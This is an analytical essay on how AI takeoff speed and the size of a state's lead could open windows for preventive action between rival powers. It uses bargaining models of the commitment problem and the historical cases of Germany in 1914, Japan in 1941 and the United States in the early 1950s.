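# How AI takeoff speed and the size of a lead shape windows for preventive action

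## What a window for preventive action is

A window for preventive action is a period in which a state can still stop a rival from becoming much stronger, but expects to lose that chance. The idea comes from the study of war, where historians have long described certain wars as preventive. In the 1980s scholars began to treat these windows as a cause of war, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera developed the argument in *Causes of War* (1999). Researchers on AI and international security now apply the idea to the United States and China, because some of them expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power between states quickly and substantially.

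Suppose states A and B both have nuclear weapons, and neither could defeat the other today without unacceptable losses. A is, for illustration, six months ahead in AI, so B's best systems can do in July what A's could do in January. One January, B's intelligence service reports that A's systems now do most of the work of A's own AI researchers. When would B's leaders feel they must act now or never?

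B's leaders would feel pressure to act now only if they believed both that A is about to pass a point after which B can neither stop it nor resist its demands, and that something B can do today would prevent this. The six months alone are not enough to establish either belief. If B's leaders see no such point ahead, they can wait. If they have no useful move, they have no window for preventive action, even though their prospects are bad.

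### Power shifts and thresholds

B fears a power shift, which is a change over time in what each side could expect to win by force or by threat. The definition includes threats because a state may fear a stronger neighbour's demands as much as its army. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy points out that even a limited shift erodes a state's bargaining leverage. He adds that limited shifts are most likely to provoke a military response when they cross an important threshold, of which the nuclear one is the clearest example. Here, a threshold means the level of capability beyond which a state can no longer stop or resist its rival.

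To locate the window for AI, writers usually work with two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, while superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all of it. Reaching either level would not by itself shift power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

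In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. If B's leaders could tolerate a rival's subnuclear dominance, their threshold is high, perhaps well past AGI. Otherwise it is lower, and they feel cornered sooner.

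The monopoly is close to what most of the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep it indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike below disastrous levels, which depends on a set of demanding technical conditions.

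B's leaders act on what they perceive, and, as Patell and Guest argue, a sufficiently severe perceived threat may raise the risk of preventive action even if the advantage is technically impossible. Belief in such an advantage also drives the race itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) lists a decisive military advantage for the first state to reach superintelligence among the assumptions that motivate a race. Waiting is easier for B if it is unsure whether such an advantage can exist, whether A is on course for it, or whether A would use it to crush B.

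### One shift, two windows

Suppose B is right that A is pulling away. B is then the declining side, even though its own AI is improving every month. It has a window of opportunity, a period in which a state is stronger against a rival than it expects to be later. The same shift gives A a window of vulnerability, a period in which a state is weaker against a rival than it expects to be later. B has a reason to force a confrontation early, while A has a reason to avoid one by conciliation or by playing down its capabilities. In Van Evera's account, the declining state wants war early and the rising state wants to avoid it until the shift is over.

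(His labels differ from these. Van Evera gives both windows to the declining state, whose chance to attack is fading and whose defences are weakening. Giving each side one window makes it easier to keep their incentives apart.)

The state that leads in AI can be the one in decline. If A has AGI and B is about to get it, A expects to lose relative strength, so the window of opportunity is A's. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low, but they find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Which side is tempted to strike therefore depends on which way the gap is moving as well as on who is in front.

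Windows also differ in length. Slow trends, such as unequal economic growth, open long windows, while a sudden military move can open one that lasts weeks. Van Evera finds both in Germany in 1914: a window of about three years before Russia completed its planned military buildup, and within it a window of several weeks, because Germany could mobilise a month faster than Russia. AI could produce either kind. Even an imagined window can be dangerous, and Van Evera writes in his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, that windows are often perceived but rarely real.

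### Prevention and preemption

Preventive action aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while preemptive action means striking first in the belief that the rival is about to attack. Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one. Van Evera reads Russia's rush to mobilise in July 1914 as preemptive, since Russian leaders thought war was coming and feared that Germany would be ready first.

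Some scholars distinguish preemption from prevention by time alone, so that preemption forestalls a near attack and prevention a distant one. Van Evera objects that this hides the motive, which determines the remedy. Both sides have an incentive to preempt, because whichever moves first gains, but only the declining side has an incentive to prevent. Better warning can calm states that fear a surprise attack, but it doesn't change the shift in power. Inspectors who could prove that A plans no attack this month would reassure B's leaders if they feared an imminent attack, but not if they feared what A will be able to demand next year.

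A preventive motive on one side can still produce a preemptive one on the other. If A's leaders see B preparing to sabotage their AI programme, they may decide to attack B first.

### Timelines, takeoff speed and lead

People arguing about AI and war often confuse three quantities that can vary separately. The timeline is when AGI arrives. Takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI goes from roughly human ability in research to far beyond it. The lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Someone who says "it's happening so fast" could mean that AGI is near or that progress after AGI will be explosive, and a government should respond differently to each.

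The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a model that the researcher Tom Davidson released in January 2023. The model put AGI at around 2043, a forecast that is now only of historical interest. Davidson separately estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them, then one to twelve months more to reach superintelligence. The transition is this fast because training a system takes far more computing power than running it. On his assumptions, a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AGI could run 100 million copies of it, all working on better AI software.

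When Astral Codex Ten tried different settings, changing the computing power required for AGI changed when AGI arrived, but most changes had little effect on the shape of the takeoff. Timing and takeoff shape are still partly linked, because AI that helps with AI research both speeds up the takeoff and makes AGI arrive sooner.

Neither quantity measures the distance between rivals. The two cases below isolate the effect of takeoff speed by holding the other two quantities fixed. In both, A reaches AGI in January 2030 and B stays six months behind at every stage.

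| | Takeoff lasts 3 months | Takeoff lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| A reaches AGI | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| B reaches AGI | July 2030 | July 2030 |
| A reaches superintelligence | April 2030 | January 2035 |
| B reaches superintelligence | October 2030 | July 2035 |

With the three-month takeoff, A has superintelligence for three months before B reaches AGI. With the five-year takeoff, B reaches AGI a tenth of the way through A's takeoff, and the two states spend most of the next five years at fairly similar levels. Only the fast takeoff gives B's leaders much reason to think that the spring of 2030 could settle everything. Moving both columns to 2040 would keep every gap the same but give the two governments ten more years to arrange an alternative to confrontation.

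The table simplifies by assuming a constant lead. Patell and Guest note that advantages in AI may compound, so that a small initial lead grows into a much larger one. In that case B would fall further behind than the table shows, and the lead when B's leaders decide would be a poor guide to the lead a year later.

### Which action the window is for

Preventive action covers coercion, sabotage and force. In a mild form, a government refuses to sell a rival the advanced chips that AI development needs. Covert sabotage of AI projects and physical attacks on data centres are more severe, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn them into a system of deterrence. War is the most extreme form. Levy keeps the term "preventive war" for forceful military responses and lists other ways to forestall decline, including covert action, arming, finding allies and economic revival. A state that only arms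 or looks for allies is not taking preventive action in the sense used here, because it strengthens itself without trying to slow its rival's growth.

Each form of preventive action has its own window. Suppose B's leaders expect A to cross the threshold in twelve months. Export controls do not remove the chips A already owns, so a shortage might take two years to hold back A's systems. In that case, B's window for export controls closed a year ago. Sabotage could work sooner, so its window may stay open until shortly before the threshold, if the damage delays A long enough to matter. Levy raises the same problem for strikes against a rival nearing a military threshold, since the benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years.

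A window for war may never have been open. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and training an AI system looks harmless. They add that a rival's approaching decisive strategic advantage might still push either state to take that chance, and they point to the nuclear danger that American leaders accepted over Cuba in 1962.

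So a claim that a window is closing is incomplete unless it specifies the action. The order in which windows close also matters. If mild measures take the longest to work, they become useless first, and a government that waits for proof may have only dangerous ones left.

### Two claims about speed

Two recurring claims seem to fit together. One is that a fast takeoff or a narrow lead creates pressure to act at once. The other is that gradual progress removes any clear moment to act.

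The claim about pressure has real support. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to run extreme risks if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in ever faster cycles. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages". But if B is six months behind A and will stay that far behind, A's advantage may be too brief to count as durable, and B's leaders have a reason to keep working and wait. A narrow lead becomes frightening when they expect something to happen within those six months that they could not later undo. Takeoff speed and the size of the lead therefore need separate treatment, even though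 the claim joins them with an "or".

The claim about gradual progress also has some support. If AI improves a little each month, B's leaders have no single event to point to. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may itself reduce the risk of preventive war.

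The word "gradual" can mean either slow or without jumps. Astral Codex Ten compares the second sense to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still very steep. Progress in the three-month column of the table could be perfectly smooth from week to week. B's leaders would see no jump, and A might cross the threshold before they agreed on what was happening.

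## Why the speed of a power shift matters as well as its size

Suppose B's leaders see A pulling away and believe the threshold is close. They still do not have to fight. A wants to avoid an attack while B can still harm it, so A could offer B something in return for restraint. Theories of preventive war have to explain why such an offer might fail, and much of the explanation is how far power shifts before the two states can make another deal.

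### The deal that should exist

War destroys things that both sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. War would cost each state $20 and give it an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that leaves each at least $31. Such splits are possible because war would cost the two states $40 in total.

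Fearon shows that such a range of deals exists if each side has a true probability of winning, the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide what they are quarrelling over. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the last two conditions are unnecessary. Two states that cannot divide a prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting.

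So it isn't enough to say that B expects to be weaker next year. Something must also prevent the two states from finding a deal or keeping to it. Fearon thinks there are two serious candidates. States have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal that both prefer to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both to the period before one state develops superintelligence and gives more weight to the second. (The essay speaks of "pre-emptive" war, but the danger it describes is preventive.)

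### The promise A cannot make

The commitment problem is that a rising state, A, cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength against a rival, B. A can promise today to share everything equally forever. Next year, when A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to choose between accepting and fighting a war it will probably lose. B's leaders already know this, and they know that no authority above the two states can hold A to its word.

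Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and Russia might have wished to promise restraint there to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia could push harder there and Austria would have to put up with it, so the promise was not worth proposing.

Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. In his model, war can be the declining state's best choice even though both states know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

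B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting harsher terms, A would gain no bargaining advantage from its growth, and B would have no reason to attack now. But both sides know that when next year comes, B will prefer the harsher terms to fighting.

A's remaining option is to compensate B today for everything B will lose later, but A can hand over only so much today. If B's expected loss exceeds that amount, no offer A can make will be enough.

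### When B fights

The prize in dispute is worth 1 in each period. B wins a war with probability p if it fights now and p′ if it fights next period or later. The winner keeps the prize for good. War reduces B's payoff by c in every period from then on, whether it wins or loses. B values anything it receives next period at δ times its value today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

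A payment of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is therefore worth

(p − c)/(1 − δ).

If B waits, the most A can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Next period A is stronger and offers B only just enough to keep it from fighting. B's prospects will then be worth (p′ − c)/(1 − δ), which B discounts by δ because they lie one period away. Waiting is worth at most

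1 + δ(p′ − c)/(1 − δ).

B fights when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

The left side grows as the fall in B's chances between this period and the next gets larger. The right side is the limit on what A can buy off. This limit is higher when war costs B more and when B is impatient, because an impatient B gives more weight to a payment today relative to later losses.

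If δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the limit is 0.12. When B's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in one period, the left side is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, twice the limit. B fights because war is worth 4 to it and waiting is worth at most 2.8. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each state, more than either could expect from war, but A would abandon it as soon as B was weak enough to accept less.

The same fall can also be spread over ten periods, in steps of 0.02. The last row of the table shows the share of the current period's prize that A must give B to keep it from fighting.

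| | Whole fall in one period | First of ten steps | Last of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance now and next period | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.42, 0.40 |
| p − δp′ | 0.24 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| Limit | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Share A must offer | 2.20 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In the fast case, A would have to give B more than twice as much as there is to give to keep the peace. In the slow case, A can keep the peace in every period by giving B a little over half the prize at first and less in each later period. B ends up equally weak in both cases, with a fifth of the prize if peace lasts until the shift ends. The slow shift doesn't protect B's position in the long run, but it lets A spread its concessions over time.

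### Where the published versions differ

Fearon's condition is the same inequality in different notation. He uses A's chance of winning instead of B's, and he counts the cost of war as a single total, which would be 2 in this example, instead of 0.2 per period.

Powell's version differs in a way that changes the answer. He looks for a condition under which war is certain no matter how the two states would share the savings from peace, and finds that the shift in power within one period must be larger than those savings. In his model war destroys a fraction d of the prize. Put in the terms used above, his condition is

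p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2 the limit is 0.35, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 no longer guarantees war. The limit rises to 0.35 because B might set the terms, even after A has become stronger, and so keep whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Waiting is then worth about 5.7 to B and fighting 4.8. The different treatment of costs has little effect, since the limit would be 0.125, almost the same as before, if A dictated the terms in Powell's model. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts.

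The right limit for AI depends on what A's strength would consist of. If A had a decisive strategic advantage, it could presumably dictate terms, so the lower limit would apply. If B still controlled something A badly needed, such as part of the chip supply chain, B could hold out for better terms and would have less reason to fight.

### What a period stands for

In these models, a period is the time two states need to notice that the balance has changed, agree on new terms and carry them out. If that takes six months, the five-year takeoff in the earlier table lasts ten periods, like the slow case here, while the three-month takeoff ends before the two governments have finished one round of talks. If both takeoffs cut B's chances from 0.6 to 0.4, only the fast one leads to war in this example, because the whole shift happens within a single period and A has only one period's worth of concessions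 to offer.

In this model, faster diplomacy does not by itself stop B from fighting. Suppose B's chances still fall by the same total over six months, but the two sides meet four times in those months instead of once. B's chances now drop by only 0.05 between meetings, but each agreement also covers only a quarter as much of the prize. With the discount factor adjusted to the shorter period (about 0.974), the left side of the condition is 0.064, above the limit of 0.031, so B still fights. Whether B fights depends on how fast power shifts relative to how fast A can transfer value to B. More frequent talks help if they let the two states agree on something besides the division of the prize, such as the pace of A's programme.

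### Slow shifts that still lead to war

Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after some delay. A slow AI takeoff therefore might not remove the danger.

The condition above depends heavily on patience. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.98 with the same ten small steps, B cares much more about the distant future. The first step then gives 0.032, above the limit of 0.024, so B fights at once. Even if A handed over the entire prize for all ten periods, B would be permanently weak afterwards, so waiting would be worth only about 17 to B, compared with 20 for fighting.

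In this example, the sudden fall leads to war if δ is above 0.75, and the ten-step fall does so if δ is above roughly 0.97. The speed of the fall changes the outcome only when δ lies between those values. If each period lasts six months, the ten-step fall takes five years, and a government that valued next year's benefits at 95% of this year's would still fight over it. The peaceful result in the table therefore requires B to be rather impatient. But however patient B is, compressing the same fall into fewer periods never makes war less likely in this model.

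The model easily reproduces a delay before war if the shift accelerates. Suppose δ is again 0.9, and B's chances fall by 0.02 in each of five periods and then by 0.1 in the sixth. The first five falls stay below the limit, so A offers B enough to keep the peace each time. Before the sixth, the left side is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, which is above 0.12, so B fights. An AI takeoff could also start slowly and then steepen, in which case several calm years would be poor evidence that B had accepted its decline.

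Powell adds another reason why a long contest can end badly, even without a shift in power. Most models assume that war is costly and deterrence is free. But a state that must spend heavily on arms indefinitely to deter its rival may come to prefer a single attempt to remove the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could keep paying for it.

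### How far the premises hold

The argument depends on a cap on concessions, and states have ways around it. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that when both sides have complete information, power shifts never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power. Instead of offering B concessions to accept a weaker position, A can limit how much B's position weakens. Chadefaux gives demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes as examples. Fearon had already allowed for this, and interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. Under that practice, a state that gained territory let others gain too.

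For AI, A could slow its programme or give B chips or access to its best models. In the numerical example, keeping the first period's fall below about 0.067, a third of the full drop, would be enough to prevent war in that period. But B has to be able to rely on the arrangement, and A could restart a paused programme or cut off access that it controls. Chips already in B's data centres, or a copy of a model that B runs itself, are harder to take back, though A could still build something better. Chadefaux's result removes the commitment problem only where states can make limits on power last, and whether they can do this for AI is much of what is in doubt.

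A concession can also backfire by strengthening the side that receives it, which invites further demands. This is the logic of salami tactics. Fearon recounts that in 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

The assumption that war permanently removes the commitment problem is harder to defend. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting would do this if both states survive. A could rebuild after a defeat, and the same shift would begin again.

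Suppose that in the example, victory holds for only a limited number of periods, after which B is back in the weak position it would have reached anyway. Fighting then beats waiting only if the victory lasts at least five periods, or two and a half years if a period is six months. On these numbers, B would do better to wait than to fight a war that set A's AI programme back by one year. B would lose much less from sabotage than from war, so a shorter delay could justify it.

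Both sides must also foresee the shift. If B's leaders don't expect it, they have no reason to act, however large it is. But they don't need to be certain of it. If they think B's chances will either drop to 0.4 next period or stay at 0.6 for good, the condition holds if they put the probability of the drop above one in three. When the rival's build-up is hidden, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, B must also decide how much to trust its own intelligence.

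In real crises, fear of a rival's growth and private information act together. Fearon does not think fear of Russian growth caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. In his reading, that fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and war then broke out because states had private information about who would fight.

A little experimental evidence supports the central mechanism. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side made an offer at each stage and the declining side accepted it or fought. The odds of winning moved towards the rising side between the stages. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller, as the condition predicts. But the shift happened in one step, so the experiment did not test whether players would have kept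 the peace if the same shift had come more slowly.

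## How often states have acted on windows

The bargaining models describe what a declining state should do if its leaders compare fighting now with waiting. The historical record is mixed on whether real leaders behave this way. Van Evera argues that nine major wars since 1756 arose at least partly from windows, or from leaders' belief in them. Other scholars point to states that saw a window, discussed it and did not act.

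### How a window can lead to war

Preventive war is the most direct of the seven mechanisms in Van Evera's theory. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because a large arms deal with Czechoslovakia was about to make Egypt much stronger, and partly because Britain and France were, for once, willing to fight on Israel's side. So a window can open when a state gains allies, as well as when its rival is growing.

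A declining state may also bargain recklessly without wanting a war. Its leaders accept a higher risk of war because fighting now looks less bad than fighting later from a weaker position. They may even treat a crisis as a test of the rival's intentions, reasoning that a rival that fights now would have fought later anyway. Van Evera finds this argument in Berlin in 1914 and in Tokyo in 1941. The argument is weak, since a rival that fights when cornered might never have attacked if left alone.

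Van Evera thinks the rising state's desire to avoid war doesn't cancel out the declining state's equally strong reason to start one, because a window also makes disputes harder for states to settle. One reason is the commitment problem. In the 1930s, for example, Arab leaders in Palestine doubted that the Zionists would honour a settlement once Jewish numbers and power had grown. An agreement is easy to reach only if it freezes the balance of power, and diplomats usually can't control what is shifting it.

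Secrecy makes matters worse, because other states can't respond to aims they don't know about. A rising state has a reason to hide its grievances until it is strong enough to press them. Hitler spoke of peace while Britain and France could still have stopped German rearmament, and both countries were slow to rearm. Van Evera suggests that the deception hurt Germany too, because Hitler might have limited his aims if he had known from the start that they would bring war with the United States.

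A rising state that expects a preventive attack may also strike first. The Russian general Nicholas Janushkevich later gave this as a reason for Russia's mobilisation in 1914. He said Russian leaders knew that Germany wanted war before Russia's arms programme was complete in 1917, and thought that mobilising late might be disastrous.

A declining state may also act in haste, either hurrying to reach a deal while it still has leverage or giving up on talks while it can still win. During the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most American policymakers found the case for an air attack compelling, and they developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth. Van Evera uses the episode to show the harm a faster crisis might have done. His example of a war caused by haste is the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted bases before Germany turned east, and he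 attacked before the Finns realised that refusing him meant war. Van Evera thinks that, with more time, Finland would probably have conceded enough to keep the peace. If Fearon is right that the Finns refused because they feared further demands, a few more weeks of talks would have changed little.

The last mechanism operates after the shift in power is over. The state that rose expects privileges to match its strength, while the state that declined fears that one concession will invite more demands.

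Van Evera argues that windows do less harm if the declining state can find allies or rebuild its strength, or if the two states have little to quarrel about. He thinks these conditions are uncommon.

### Why an advantage may not be enough

The best-known challenge came from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). Lebow examined Germany and Russia from 1905 to 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, and, more briefly, the Soviet Union and China. In each case the stronger state assumed its rival was hostile and would keep arming. Yet Germany held back for years while it was stronger than Russia, and the United States never used its nuclear advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

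Lebow concludes that leaders with a relative advantage will go to war only if they also find the absolute losses in lives and wealth bearable and are willing to take personal responsibility for the war. He suggests that absolute losses matter more as the expected war becomes more destructive. If so, calculations of relative gains would be least reliable for predicting decisions about nuclear war.

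American leaders may have held back because they were unwilling to accept the harm a war would do, but they may also have doubted that they would win. In May 1949 the United States was still the only state with atomic bombs, yet a committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that month that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), raises the more basic objection that Lebow's cases mostly concern states that were ahead at the time, and that a state can be ahead without expecting to fall behind. The cases may therefore be better evidence of what states do with an advantage than of what they do when they expect to lose one.

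Levy proposes that the preventive motive depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they think they could win now at an acceptable cost. It also depends on their attitude to risk, the military's political influence, and domestic troubles that threaten their hold on power. The speed of the decline is therefore one influence among several. Levy offers these as hypotheses and does not estimate how much each one matters.

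In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people tended to choose a sure gain over a gamble that was worth more on average, but they took gambles that were worse on average to avoid a sure loss. If leaders behave the same way, a decline that looks certain could lead them to start a war even when its expected outcome is worse than the decline. Leaders of a rising state, who expect a nearly certain gain, would probably be cautious.

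A very large advantage can weaken the motive for preventive war. Levy notes that a state far stronger than its rival faces no immediate threat, while a weak state has little hope of winning such a war. The temptation should be greatest for a state that could still win but expects to lose that ability soon.

### Germany in 1914

In the summer of 1914, German leaders thought they were about to lose their chance of winning a war against Russia and France. Russia planned to complete its military buildup by 1917, and France was enlarging its army. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in July that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now". Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, the chancellor, was less eager. Van Evera thinks Bethmann-Hollweg judged the window too small to justify choosing a war with Russia and France, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia.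 In 1918 Bethmann-Hollweg conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

According to Levy, German civilian leaders refused their generals' requests for preventive war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. By 1914 the generals were pressing harder and had more influence, partly because the civilians knew little about military planning and deferred to them.

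This helps to reconcile Lebow's reading with Van Evera's. Germany held back while it was simply stronger, and it risked war once the Russian programme limited how long its advantage would last. But the generals' influence grew over the same period, and a single case can't separate the two explanations.

Other pressures also made war more likely. Moltke had called war unavoidable in 1912, which made delay look pointless. Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austrian counterpart, feared that the empire's Slav soldiers would soon refuse to fight for Germans and Magyars. Some historians think fear of socialism and disorder at home pushed leaders in both countries towards war. German planners also saw a first-move advantage in seizing the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise. They kept the plan secret even from senior civilians, who therefore bargained as if mobilisation would still leave time for diplomacy.

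The window shortened that time further. On 30 July Moltke argued against waiting for the outcome of talks because, if they failed, Germany would enter the war in the worst possible conditions. Britain was then promoting a compromise under which Austria would halt in Belgrade, and Van Evera thinks a few more days might have produced a settlement.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders expected several advantages to disappear at nearly the same time. Japan had begun a secret naval buildup in 1937, and the United States had responded in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940. This gave Japan a brief superiority in the Pacific, which new American ships would end between 1942 and 1944. American reinforcements in the Philippines were due by early 1942. The war in Europe had left French, Dutch and British colonies in Asia exposed, and the German invasion of the Soviet Union made a Soviet attack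 from the north less likely. In July 1941 the United States imposed an oil embargo, which would leave the Japanese navy without fuel within two years.

Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, said in September that Japan still had a chance of winning but was growing weaker as its enemy grew stronger. Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, warned in November that Japan could become "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it did nothing. Japanese leaders also believed that the United States would eventually go to war with them anyway.

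Time pressure worsened the Japanese leaders' decisions. In early September the senior policy group set itself a deadline of 10 October to decide on war. The deadline slipped, but on 23 October the army chief of staff still refused to spend four or five days on further study. Van Evera finds that the group apparently never seriously examined whether Japan could defeat the United States and Britain. Tojo's predecessor as prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, had thought a compromise with Washington was possible. Tojo, then a minister in Konoye's cabinet, opposed exploring one because it would take too long, and he feared the United States would break any agreement once it was stronger.

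Japan's plan depended on a German victory in Europe, which looked doubtful by the spring of 1942. Van Evera infers that if Japan had waited until then, it might never have attacked. The approaching deadline led its leaders to act before they could discover that their assumption about Germany was wrong.

Japan's window was only part of the cause. Its leaders already wanted an empire in Asia that could supply its own raw materials, and in 1940 the army had urged them to seize the chance that the European war offered. American policy also helped create the deadline. Levy suggests that the United States may have used economic pressure partly to stop Japan from eroding its own global position. If so, preventive coercion by the United States gave Japan a reason for preventive war. Export controls on AI chips are only a rough modern parallel, because chips, unlike oil, are not used up.

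### The United States from 1950 to 1954

American leaders saw a window in the early 1950s but did not go to war with the Soviet Union. After the Korean War began in 1950, US defence spending rose from $13.1 billion (4.6% of national output) to $46.6 billion (12.8%) in 1954. The buildup gave the United States a large advantage, but officials expected that advantage to fade as Soviet forces grew.

Drawing on research by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Van Evera shows that American policy closely followed the expected balance of power. In 1950 and 1951, when officials thought the United States was weak but gaining, they were cautious and did not plan to send troops to reopen the routes to Berlin if the Soviet Union cut the city off. From 1952 they planned to do so, and to begin a general war if Berlin itself came under attack. Soviet policy became more cautious over the same period.

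In 1953 a presidential study group warned that the United States' position would weaken with time and recommended a more aggressive political strategy, though it admitted that this carried a substantial risk of general war. That September, President Eisenhower wondered in a message to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment.

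Several things made it easier to let the window close. American officials expected to lose their superiority but to end up roughly equal to the Soviet Union, not at its mercy. Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death in 1953, so a later war seemed less certain. A preventive war would also have been very destructive, and America's allies would have objected. Van Evera counts the absence of war as a failed prediction of his theory and concludes that a window under such conditions may lead states to risk war but not to start one.

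American planners saw another window about a decade later. The American Prospect (1994) reports that from 1957 the US military prepared plans for a nuclear first strike, based on its growing lead in land-based missiles. Planners expected a temporary advantage around 1963, but no attack followed. (The magazine calls the planned strike preemptive. In the terms used here, a lead that will soon disappear is a preventive motive.)

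Levy's four expectations separate the two wars from the case of restraint fairly well.

| | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | United States, early 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of expected decline | Two or three years | Two years for oil, one to three for naval strength | Gradual |
| Expected position afterwards | Likely defeat in war | Helplessness | Rough equality |
| Later war | Widely thought unavoidable | Thought likely | Less certain after 1953 |
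| Winning now at acceptable cost | The army thought so | The naval chief saw a chance, but leaders barely studied it | Cost thought too high |
| Outcome | War | War | Tougher policy, no war |

The table can't show which expectation mattered most. All four were more threatening in Germany and Japan than in the United States, so the faster expected decline may have contributed a lot or very little. To isolate the effect of speed, we would need two states that faced similar futures at different speeds, and no two of these three cases fit that description.

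### Real windows and imagined ones

Van Evera argues that windows are often imagined but rarely real. He names ten that either did not exist or were too small to exploit, including Germany's in 1914 and Japan's in 1941. He also lists three preventive wars that succeeded: Japan's against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American war against Iraq in 1991.

The tally depends on judging each window by how the war ended. It counts Germany's 1940 window as a failure because Germany lost the larger war, even though it defeated France within weeks. That may be a fair judgment of Hitler's strategy, but leaders can't use a war's outcome to recognise a false window in advance. Van Evera leaves open what causes these false perceptions.

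German leaders were right that Russia was building up its army in 1914, and Japanese leaders were right that their country was running out of oil. Their larger mistake was believing that war would improve their position. Similarly, a government that is falling behind in AI could be right about the threat and still have no useful way to remove it.

### Measuring shifts in power

Fast shifts in the balance of power may look rare when power is measured by whole economies and more common when it is measured by armed forces alone. Populations and steel industries usually grow slowly, while a government can expand its armed forces much faster, as the United States did after 1950. Debs and Monteiro argue that power shifts result from decisions to arm.

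The balance can also shift when neither state is building up its arms. Van Evera notes that a state fighting on one border leaves its other borders exposed, which gives its neighbours a brief opportunity.

Even exact figures for armed forces are not enough to tell whether a shift matters, because that also depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs. Van Evera gives the example of two armies whose ratio changes from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker needs less than a 2:1 advantage to conquer its rival, the change opens a large window. If it needs 3:1, neither side can conquer the other before or after the change.

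Figures for industry and armed forces are an even weaker guide to AI. They would include the electricity that data centres use and any increase in military spending, but not a software improvement that makes existing computers far more useful. A state could therefore fall well behind without these figures changing much.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

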